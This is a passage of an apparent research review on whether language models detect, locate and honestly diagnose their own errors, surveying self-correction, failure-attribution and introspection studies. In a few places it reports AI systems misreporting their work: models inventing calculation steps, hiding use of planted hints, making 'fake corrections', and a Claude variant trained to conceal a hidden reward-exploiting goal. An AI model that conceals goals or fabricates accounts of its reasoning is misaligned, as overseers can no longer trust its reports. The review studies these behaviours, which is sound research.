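Models often announced a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. Wu and colleagues write that this almost always happened when a model announced an error without correcting it, but the rate appears lower in at least one case in their own figures. For Qwen2.5 on multiplication, repeats made up a quarter of all uncorrected errors, which works out to at most about 40% of the errors it announced but did not correct.

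The difficulty of checking can't explain the failure, because recognition also fell sharply on Sudoku, where moves are easy to check. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the mismatch between planted and natural errors, which remained despite the near-complete coverage. The mismatch probably remained because natural errors depend on context. A planted error usually replaces a step the model would have got right, so it conflicts with the model's own calculation. When the model makes its own error, the wrong step is the one to which it assigns the highest probability, so recalculating tends to produce the same step.

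The models were tiny by current standards, and the natural errors came from a related version of each model, so they were not strictly its own. Wu and colleagues also didn't train any model on these tasks with reinforcement learning, so their experiment shows that one kind of supervised training fails, but not that reinforcement learning would have succeeded.

### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. When the user's message claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, the model replied that the answer is 2, but it ended its turn without a correction when the claim was already in its own reply.

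Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

On grade-school problems with altered solutions, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in its own reply. The relative drop in accuracy, called the blind spot, was 97% (1 − 0.019/0.652). The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own reply.

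Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, which is the best evidence here that their training changes how they treat errors. Qwen3-14B allows a direct comparison because it can run with or without a long chain of thought. It recovered from errors in its own reply 84.3% of the time with the chain of thought and 11.7% without. Adding just the word "Wait" after the error raised recovery without the chain of thought to 86.8%, so the model evidently already had the knowledge it needed.

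Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while in two datasets generated by reasoning models the median example contained 30 and 170 of them. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning dataset reduced its blind spot by 76%. Part of that reduction occurred because the model became worse at correcting some errors in the user's message, which lowers the ratio used to measure the blind spot. But the model also became better at correcting errors in its own reply, with accuracy on the altered grade-school solutions rising from 1.9% to 36.3%.

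This success looks inconsistent with the failure that Wu and colleagues report, but Tsui's main tests also used errors that the model had not made, either artificial slips or errors from other models' solutions. Tsui then took natural errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had left uncorrected in their own output, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which Tsui treats as a lower bound on the share of errors that they knew enough to catch.

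Putting the error in the user's message changes who seems to have made it and also gives the model a new turn in which to start again. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects. The score counts only correct final answers, so a model can get credit by ignoring the faulty solution and solving the problem from scratch.

### Errors in long chains of thought

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traced reasoning models' errors through long chains of thought to see what the models do with them. (A different group wrote *Feedback Friction*.) These chains often contain several complete solutions, because the model reaches an answer and then tries another approach.

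The researchers had a strong language model mark the errors in each chain. For each error, a model went through the earlier errors, nearest first, and scored each from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to have caused that error. The first to reach a set threshold became the error's parent. An error with no parent became the root of a new tree, and the trees together form the "forest of errors" in the paper's title. When the researchers corrected a root, new errors appeared much more slowly. When they corrected only its descendants, the root continued to cause new errors.

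On the 2025 AIME competition, Qwen3-8B's first solutions averaged 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors per tree, and its later solutions averaged 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors per tree. A first solution therefore has roughly 49 marked errors, yet the model answers 61% of these problems correctly. Either most of the marked errors are harmless or later fixed, or the marking is too strict. The counts are probably more useful for comparing solutions than for measuring how often the model goes wrong.

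Jiang and colleagues conclude that reflection corrects very few of the models' errors. Models reflected less often and less thoroughly in later solutions. From Qwen3-8B's first solution to its last, the frequency of reflection fell by 62.5%. A score for the depth of reflection, which is low when a reflection finds only superficial errors, fell by 82.1%.

They also inserted text telling the model that it had made an error, which removed the need for detection. They did this with Qwen3-8B on a set of mathematics and science problems, targeting errors from the first fifth of the reasoning, and sorted the responses into three types:

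| Response | In first solutions | In later solutions |
|---|---|---|
| True correction: the model identifies and fixes the error | 67.1% | 4.7% |
| Fake correction: the model edits the text but keeps following the faulty logic | 32.4% | 64.2% |
| Refusal: the model denies the error or leaves it in place | 0.5% | 31.1% |

The 4.7% is what remains after subtracting the two reported figures for later solutions. Even in first solutions, nearly a third of the responses only looked like corrections, so counting the places where a model admits a mistake would overstate how many mistakes it fixes. The decline in later solutions is harder to interpret because the errors came early, so a later warning also came after the model had built more reasoning on them. The distance between error and warning might alone explain much of the drop.

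The paper's claim that later solutions do harm is less convincing. Jiang and colleagues tested five models on two benchmarks and excluded cases where both the first and later solutions were right. In the remaining cases, later solutions corrected a wrong first answer 0.9% to 7.1% of the time and replaced a right one with a wrong one 13.0% to 21.2% of the time. If these figures described final answers, dropping the later solutions should raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 by about four points. When the researchers stopped the model once its interim answers agreed, accuracy went from 61.1% to 61.3% and the output shrank by 45%. The later solutions seem to have been mostly unnecessary rather than harmful.

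### Better answers, more corrections or better diagnoses

Better answers after training to reason do not by themselves show that a model has learned to check its work. SCoRe raised first-attempt accuracy on mathematics by 7.4 points, more than the 4.4 points that revision then added. A longer chain of thought also gives a model more room to calculate, even if it corrects nothing.

There is good evidence that training can make models correct errors more often. SCoRe nearly doubled the share of programming problems that a second attempt fixed, and reasoning models recover from planted errors that other models do not correct. The evidence is weaker for errors that reasoning models make themselves, and results from Qwen3-8B suggest that many apparent corrections change nothing.

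None of these experiments shows that training teaches correct diagnosis, because none compared a model's explanation of an error with the error's real cause. In one of Kumar and colleagues' printed examples, the model corrected an error without mentioning what had gone wrong. It had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 is divided by 7, and answered 1. The standard instruction that followed listed "lack of understanding of the question" as a possible cause of any error, but the model had understood the question and got the division wrong. On its second attempt it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, calculated 4 × 6 × 1 = 24 and gave the correct answer, 3. Even when a model names a fault, its chain of thought may not report the process that produced the answer.

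Yan, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *ReBeCA*, looked for features of reflections that lead to success. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, revised their answers to MATH problems over several prompted rounds. A causal analysis identified two features, an emphasis on clarity and organisation in the second round and an emphasis on specificity in the fourth. When the researchers prompted for these features on 50 AIME problems, either one alone raised the four models' combined total from 53 correct answers out of 200 to 64, but both together gave 51. The gain from specificity came entirely from the 4-billion-parameter model. These results are too uneven to support general advice on how to prompt for reflections. The features also describe only how a reflection is written, so a reflection could have both and still give the wrong cause of an error.

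## Finding the step that caused the failure

To judge whether a model has named the real cause of an error, researchers need an independent record of what went wrong. The step where the error occurred is the easiest part of that record to define, but it is still hard to define in long tasks.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out when comparing the rankings. This mistake led the team to answer five at step 19, when the correct count was six.

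### A counterfactual definition

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this idea into a formal definition. (A different Zhang led the study with the logarithm example.) Let τ be a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from keeping everything before step t and replacing step t with a correct action. Step t is decisive if

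Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several steps are decisive, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the film example, correcting step 16 would change the answer to six, and no earlier step contains a mistake.

The result depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would count even an agent's harmless typing error at step 3 as the cause, because correcting it and then making every later step correct would also produce the answer six. The definition works better if the same agents continue from the corrected step without having their later mistakes fixed.

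### Four hard cases

Two errors can each be enough to cause a failure. Suppose another step had dropped a second shared film, so that the team answered four. Correcting either step alone would give five, which is still wrong. Neither step is decisive, so under the definition the failure has no cause. The definition would have to cover sets of steps that need correcting together.

A failure can also have more than one decisive step. Suppose that at step 18 an agent had checked the count against the table and missed the omission. Correcting either step 16 or step 18 would prevent the failure, but under the definition, step 16 is the decisive one only because it came first. Someone writing a rule might learn more from step 18, because a working check would catch other mistakes too. However, a missed check doesn't by itself explain a failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs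 an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a study that also found such lapses in many successful runs.

If the plan had named the wrong ranking, the agents could have carried it out perfectly and still failed. The definition correctly identifies the plan as the cause if a better plan would have led to success. Deciding what counts as a correction is difficult. A new plan that contained the answer would make almost any run succeed, so the correction should use only what the agent could have known at the time. It can also be unclear which agent is to blame. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervising agent that told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked on an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem.

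Some failures appear in only some repeated runs. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that a test can pass once and fail the next time without any change to the system. If agents would succeed in 40% of continuations from an uncorrected step, one success after a correction proves little. A better measure of the step's effect is

p₁ − p₀,

where p₁ is the chance of success after the corrected step and p₀ is the chance after the original one. Estimating either chance takes repeated runs.

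Using probabilities also distinguishes the most damaging step from the step that made failure inevitable. If the chance of success falls from 60% to 20% at step 4 and from 20% to zero at step 9, step 4 did the most damage, but failure became inevitable only at step 9.

### Testing a suspected step

Many researchers use the counterfactual definition without running the counterfactual. Instead, a person or a model reads the finished log and estimates what would have happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found only one paper that restored a run partway through and continued it with the same agent, and the other found three.

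Ma and colleagues test proposed causes by rerunning the agents. Their method, DoVer, splits the log of a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan, and a model proposes a faulty step in each part. DoVer then edits the plan or an instruction at that step and continues the run from there. This turned 18% of failed runs into successes on one benchmark and 28% on another. DoVer confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the proposed causes and left the rest undecided. A successful rerun is also imperfect evidence that the proposed step caused the failure, because a helpful new instruction can make up for an error elsewhere.

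Restoring a run exactly is difficult because a saved state can leave out something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The final outcomes had matched even without this fix, so it is unclear how often the problem would change the diagnosed cause of a failure.

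### First mistakes in short reasoning

Locating a mistake is simpler in a short chain of thought. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 chains from Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, including sorting words and multi-step arithmetic. For four tasks, at least three people looked for the first logical mistake in each chain. Their agreement was 0.98 or higher on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. For the fifth task, a program did most of the labelling.

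The first mistake in a chain of reasoning is not necessarily the one that caused a wrong answer. For each of the four human-labelled tasks, 300 chains were chosen, 255 with wrong answers and 45 with right ones. On logical deduction, 294 of the chains contained a mistake, so at least 39 of the right answers came from flawed reasoning. On arithmetic, only 238 chains contained a marked mistake, so at least 17 of the wrong answers came from chains with none marked.

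Models often failed to find the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. GPT-4 did best, with an average accuracy of 52.9% when asked about each step separately and 39.8% when given the whole chain at once. PaLM 2 reached at most 24.7% on its own chains. Asking about each step also led to more false alarms in chains without a mistake, probably because each extra question gave the model another chance to report a mistake that wasn't there.

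To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the steps before its first mistake and had it rewrite the mistaken step. They sampled up to eight replacements to find one that differed from the original, then let the model finish. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step.

Knowing the error's location clearly helped, but on every task most wrong answers stayed wrong, so the title's claim that models "can correct" errors is somewhat overstated. The procedure also helped the model by rejecting repeats of the original step. PaLM 2 did not have to say what was wrong with the step, so its corrections are not evidence that it diagnosed the errors correctly.

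Restarting from the true location of the mistake can still turn a right answer into a wrong one. On the task of tracking shuffled objects, restarting fixed 43.9% of the wrong answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. By the revision formula, it would help only a model that was right less than about 87% of the time. This estimate is rough because the 6.7% represents only three chains. In simulations with less reliable locations, gains generally exceeded losses once about 60–70% of the locations were correct, a level that no model reached on average.

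### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

Li also separated detection, location and correction, but had each model work on its own errors. The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its own errors. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. DeepSeek solved 94.0% of the 500 word problems and corrected 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%). GPT-3.5 solved 66.4% and corrected 26.8% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70.4% and corrected 29.1%.

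This difference could easily be due to chance. If DeepSeek had corrected three more errors, its rate would have been 26.7%, almost the same as GPT-3.5's. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates.

The gap was much larger when the models had up to three rounds of checking and solving again. GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 60.8%, compared with 20.0% for DeepSeek. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Li reports the highest rate reached across the rounds, so part of the gain may come from extra attempts.

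Li's explanation is that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors because those errors are "deeper". If so, each model should correct its calculation errors more often than its errors in logic or in understanding the question, but Li doesn't report correction rates by type of error.

Selection could produce the same pattern even if the models made the same kinds of error. DeepSeek solved 470 problems and missed 30, so its errors probably come from the problems it finds hardest. Many of GPT-3.5's 168 errors are probably on problems it could solve on another attempt. Faulty answer keys would have a similar effect. Five could account for 17% of DeepSeek's errors but only 3% of GPT-3.5's, and the models could not fix those errors by reviewing their work. Comparing the models on problems that all three got wrong would reduce this bias.

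A strong model's remaining errors do not always resist correction. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview made few errors on satisfiability problems, a task that is easy to check, and it corrected all of them.

Li tested location only indirectly, by giving each model a self-generated hint about the faulty step. With the hints, the share of errors corrected fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 of 30. Tyen and colleagues found that giving models the correct location helps, so incorrect locations could plausibly explain the decline in the two weaker models.

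### Failed runs with several agents

Zhang and colleagues extended the search to agents. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm built 126 of the systems, and their runs had at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, which people designed, and had up to 130 steps.

The researchers asked a judge model, mainly GPT-4o, which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive error. They tried three methods:

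- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- Step by step: the judge reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it did not have the correct answer to the original question.

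| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log identified the agent most accurately, but on the short runs every method was worse than random choice at locating the step. With the correct answer available, the step-by-step method reached 25.5% accuracy on those runs. All three methods had close to zero accuracy on the longest runs.

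Some of the difficulty came from the prompt. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short version of the human annotators' instructions. These changes raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6% to 24% when it read each Magentic-One log in one pass and had the correct answer to the task.

The human labels are also uncertain. Three experts spent 84 hours on them, or about 27 minutes per run, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They settled the uncertain ones through discussion and then checked one another's work. Every run ended up with an agreed label, but each label is still a judgement, based on the log, about what a correction would have changed.

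Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those runs, the agents had made several attempts, each with its own possible errors. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answers matched 53% of the certain labels and 7% of the uncertain ones, while GPT-4o's matched 44% and 24%. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the judge's apparent mistakes are disagreements about ambiguous cases.

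### Current accuracy

Models have become much better at finding the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on part of Who&When by prompting them directly.

| Model | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
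| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 longer ones, so Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by one run on the longer set.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity contains information about which step was the decisive error, even when the model's answer is wrong. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The probe scored how likely each step in a log was to be the decisive error, and the highest-scoring step became the prediction. On the short runs, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found the right step at most 14.3% of the time when prompted, while its probe reached 47.6%. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

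That name is too strong, because the probe learned from labelled runs in the same benchmark and the prompted model did not. The probe could have picked up patterns such as where in a run errors usually occur or which agents make them. A classifier trained only on such surface features would show how much of the gap between the probe and the prompted model they explain.

Their second method, grafting, changes the model's answer by adjusting some of its attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text. The researchers used labelled runs to find heads that focus on the faulty step, and separately found heads that strongly influence the step number in the answer. During a new diagnosis, the method takes a vote among the first set of heads to choose a step, then pushes the second set towards that step's number. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy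 on short runs to 30.2%. The experiments covered only models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the strongest models have a similar gap.

DeFA, the method of Deng and colleagues, organises the log before choosing a step:

1. It links each request to its result and each step to later steps that use its content. If the log is long, a model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.
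2. A model marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. The model traces where each problem came from and whether later steps used, worsened or corrected it.
4. A final model call compares the candidates. It considers whether a correct action was possible at each point and whether that action would have saved the run.

With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the labelled step in 52.7% of all 184 runs, compared with 43.5% for the best competing method and 17.9% for the same model reading the whole log at once. Tracing how problems spread seems to matter most, since accuracy fell to 40.2% when the final call included the same candidate steps without the traced links. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, the full method reached only 17.2%. DeFA does not run the counterfactual in its last stage, so its diagnosis remains a prediction.

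The advantage over a simple prompt may be smaller with stronger models. Across the two columns, GPT-5.6 Terra identified the correct step in 43 of 91 runs (47%), on nearly the same mix of short and long runs.

DeFA scored 80.3% on 300 runs from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, but those runs seem to be much easier, since GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% on them just by reading the log all at once. To build the dataset, researchers replayed the start of each run and inserted one error. This labels the faulty step much more clearly than a debate among annotators does, but inserted errors may stand out more than natural ones, as they did in Wu and colleagues' arithmetic and Sudoku experiments.

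Evidence is also harder to find in much longer logs. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) had judges look for the earliest harmful error in 33 runs of research agents, with a median length of 39,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 found it in 18.2% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 9.1%. After three further prompts to look for unread evidence, these rates rose to 24.2% and 15.2%. On the short Who&When runs, where little was left to read, further prompts often made judges abandon correct answers.

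### Own errors and other models' errors

Most of this evidence concerns models reading logs that other models produced. Zheng and colleagues and Deng and colleagues, for example, used newer models to judge existing runs. Li, by contrast, tested models on their own errors. Tyen and colleagues had PaLM 2 correct its own chains, but of the five models that searched those chains for mistakes, only one was PaLM 2 itself. They warn that PaLM 2's results on its own chains are probably biased, and call for research on how judging one's own chains differs from judging another model's.

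Some experiments fall between testing a model on its own errors and testing it on another model's. In the short Who&When runs, the agents and the main judge all used GPT-4o, but the judge read the agents' work as a log in a new conversation. Raj and colleagues collected 50 failed runs by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and had the same two models classify the causes. The scores they report for each judge cover both its own runs and the other model's, combined.

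A model that can diagnose another model's errors may not be able to diagnose its own. It may repeat the mistake when reviewing its work, and it may be less likely to correct an error that appears in its own reply, as Self-Correction Bench showed. Moving the log to a new conversation could make corrections more likely, but it would not change the knowledge and tendencies that led to the mistake. Poor results on other models' errors are more likely to carry over to a model's own, at least when the difficulty is searching a long log. Several models could judge both their own and one another's failures on the same tasks to test this directly.

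One study gives little reason to think that models can reliably find the step that caused a failure. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) told Qwen3-8B to identify the first fatal error in each of its failed answers to HotpotQA questions and assign it to one of five categories. In 96 of 100 first diagnoses, the model gave the format of the answer as the error. In one example printed in the paper, it did this twice before identifying that it had looked for the information in the wrong place, and then answered correctly. The study has no human labels for the real errors, and the forced format of the diagnosis and the strict scoring of answers may both have biased the diagnoses towards formatting. It also tested only one small model.

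Deng and colleagues report a more encouraging result for models learning from their own runs. They used DeFA to analyse failures in a system that writes reusable instructions for spreadsheet tasks. The same model learned the instructions and took the test. Accuracy on 100 new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher with DeFA than with the system's original failure analysis. The experiment measured only later performance, so it doesn't show how often DeFA found the right step.

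## Whether the cause a model names is the real one

Finding the step where a task went wrong does not explain why the model took it. For the explanation, developers often ask the model that made the error. The argument for doing so is that the error is the model's own:

1. A model has access to the process that produced its answer.
2. When someone asks what went wrong, the model uses that access instead of guessing.
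3. It honestly reports what it finds.

If all three premises hold, a model's account of its error should be better than an outsider's. People make a similar assumption about themselves, and it is often false. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that were demonstrably not the causes.

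A model can also diagnose an error correctly without special access to its own workings. For example, any careful reader can see where a minus sign disappears between two lines of a chain of thought. The argument matters for causes that the text does not show, which include most of the gaps and habits that a good rule has to address.

### Access to the process

In at least one case, a model's account of its own process was false. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at around 92, while a parallel path worked out that the last digit was 5. Together these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

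Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide.

Suppose the estimate had been a little too low and the model had answered 85. It would probably say that it forgot to carry the 1, because a pupil who forgets to carry gets 85. That diagnosis would be false, because the model's method doesn't carry digits. But a false diagnosis can still lead to a useful rule. Telling the model to write out the carrying might work, because it would replace the mental method with a written one.

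The addition example concerns a correct answer to one kind of problem, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation. The example shows that a model can lack access to one of its own processes, but other experiments suggest that models have some access to their processes.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted known states in Claude models and asked the models about them. To represent capital letters, for example, Lindsey subtracted a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capitals. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations while it read a question about whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, and linked the thought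 to loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time with the best settings, and Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can explain its own error. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and in the next turn the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations that came before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal state, so it had some real access to that state. But Lindsey had inserted the word both times, so the model was wrong to accept it as intentional.

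Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that success at noticing injected thoughts may reflect a general sense that something is unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's original test, also reported injected thoughts on these trials. The models still could not tell the two kinds of interference apart when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, which might have done better. If their explanation is right, this ability might help a model notice an error without giving it any information about the cause.

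They also re-examined experiments in which a model learned from examples to predict labels computed from its own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words predicted the labels as well as the model did. When the researchers used labels with no link to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

Other researchers have tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider can. In a 2024 experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, and each model predicted itself better than an equally informed second model did. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be simulating its own response to the question, which would show which answer it tends to give but not why. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports that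 frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways, although the ability did not readily transfer across models or tasks.

Song and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than other models' judgements did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-report.

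*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides the most direct recent support for the first premise. Its experiments changed a model's hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and the model's reports reflected those changes. This shows that the model has some access to its hidden states, but the access is unreliable. The experiments also covered only planted concepts and predicted behaviour, and did not test models' explanations of ordinary mistakes.

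### Not knowing and not admitting

Even a model with access to its own reasoning may not use it when explaining an answer. Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, a value it could not easily calculate. Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to the hinted answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models used hints researchers had planted in their prompts but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought.

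When a model's explanation of its error leaves out the real cause, the model may lack information about the cause, or it may have that information and not disclose it. These cases look identical in a transcript but need different remedies. A model that lacks the information needs more evidence, such as a test result or a second run, while one that doesn't disclose it needs different training or a different question.

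Anthropic describes a case in which a model seems to have withheld information it had. Researchers had trained a variant of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models (programs that score a model's replies during training). The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found internal features that represented those biases. In the addition example, Claude seems more likely to lack the information, because nothing suggests that it represents its arithmetic in a form it could describe.

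*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports experiments in which an injected "pain" state changed a model's behaviour. Researchers could detect the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control runs, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. These results show that the information was present and that the model could learn to report it, but they do not establish that the untrained model could already identify the state but withheld it. Similarly, when a probe finds the faulty step in a log and the prompted model does not, this does not establish that the model could identify the step but withheld it.

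Training can also suppress introspective reports without removing the ability to make them. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to refuse the introspection exercises, and that versions trained not to refuse did better. A low score on such a test may therefore be partly due to refusals.

For ordinary mistakes, a developer could show the model its faulty answer as someone else's work, so that pointing out the mistake involves no admission. If the model identifies the mistake there but leaves it out of its own account, ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the omission. This would not prove concealment, because the model may not have looked for errors in its own reply (the self-correction blind spot).

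### Three tests of a diagnosis

A developer does not need to settle what models can know about themselves in order to check a particular diagnosis. Three questions help:

- Does the diagnosis match a cause that is already known, for instance because a researcher planted it?
- Does the diagnosis change when the errors change?
- Does acting on the diagnosis remove the error?

The most direct test is to compare the cause a model names with the real one, but this requires already knowing the real cause. In an experiment summarised by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make decisions using a randomly generated weight for each feature of a choice. Because they had set the weights, they could check the models' reports of them, and the reports were accurate. The models may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing a decision as they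 made it. Stored knowledge would still be enough to diagnose errors caused by a habit, since a habit is a lasting feature of a model. It isn't clear that models store similar knowledge about habits they acquired in ordinary training.

Labels for natural errors are much less certain than planted causes. For *ReflectEvo* (2025), GPT-4o proposed error types and human annotators adjusted them. Agreement reached a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels also overlap and are very broad. "Logic and reasoning errors" applied to 88.4% of cases, so a model that always blamed its logic would usually match the label while giving almost no information about the specific cause.

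Researchers can check whether a diagnosis changes when the error changes. This check needs no labels, so it is useful when nobody knows the true cause. It resembles Lindsey's grounding requirement, that a report about an internal state must change if the state changes. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise requires a causal connection between the state and the report. Errors are easier to vary than internal states because a researcher only has to change the text the model reads.

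Checking whether a model's diagnosis changes from error to error cannot establish whether the diagnosis is correct, because different errors can share a cause and varied diagnoses can all be wrong. The test is therefore most informative when it includes errors that cannot have the usual cause.

### Real errors and invented ones

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, ran a test of this kind. (A different Ma led the work on DoVer.) They studied automatic prompt optimisation, in which one model improves the instructions for another:

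1. The target model answers training questions using the current prompt.
2. The optimiser reads some of the wrong answers beside the correct ones and writes feedback on what caused the errors.
3. The optimiser rewrites the prompt using its feedback.
4. The procedure scores the new prompts, keeps the best and repeats.

GPT-4 was the optimiser, and the targets were GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B. The four tasks were counting objects in a list, following directions, recognising sarcasm, and choosing the question that fits a given answer.

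In an early test, Ma and colleagues compared this procedure with one in which GPT-4 reworded the prompts without seeing any errors. When both used the same method of searching for good prompts, rewording did about as well on many of the tasks, which raised doubts about the feedback.

The researchers then replaced the real errors with invented ones by altering Llama's recorded answers to the training questions and sampling "errors" from the altered records. They left the rest of the procedure unchanged. On questions with two options, GPT-4 was presumably explaining mistakes on questions that Llama had answered correctly. On three of the four tasks, the resulting prompts still scored about the same as those based on real errors. On the fourth, object counting, they scored slightly lower, although the best scores were close.

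The researchers also had GPT-4 group the feedback on object counting by the problem it raised. They compared feedback on Llama's invented errors, Llama's real errors and GPT-3.5's real errors. The main groups largely overlapped, and groups found in only one set generally made up less than 2% of that set's feedback. GPT-4 often raised the concern that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one object, sometimes even when the prompt already told the model to count them that way.

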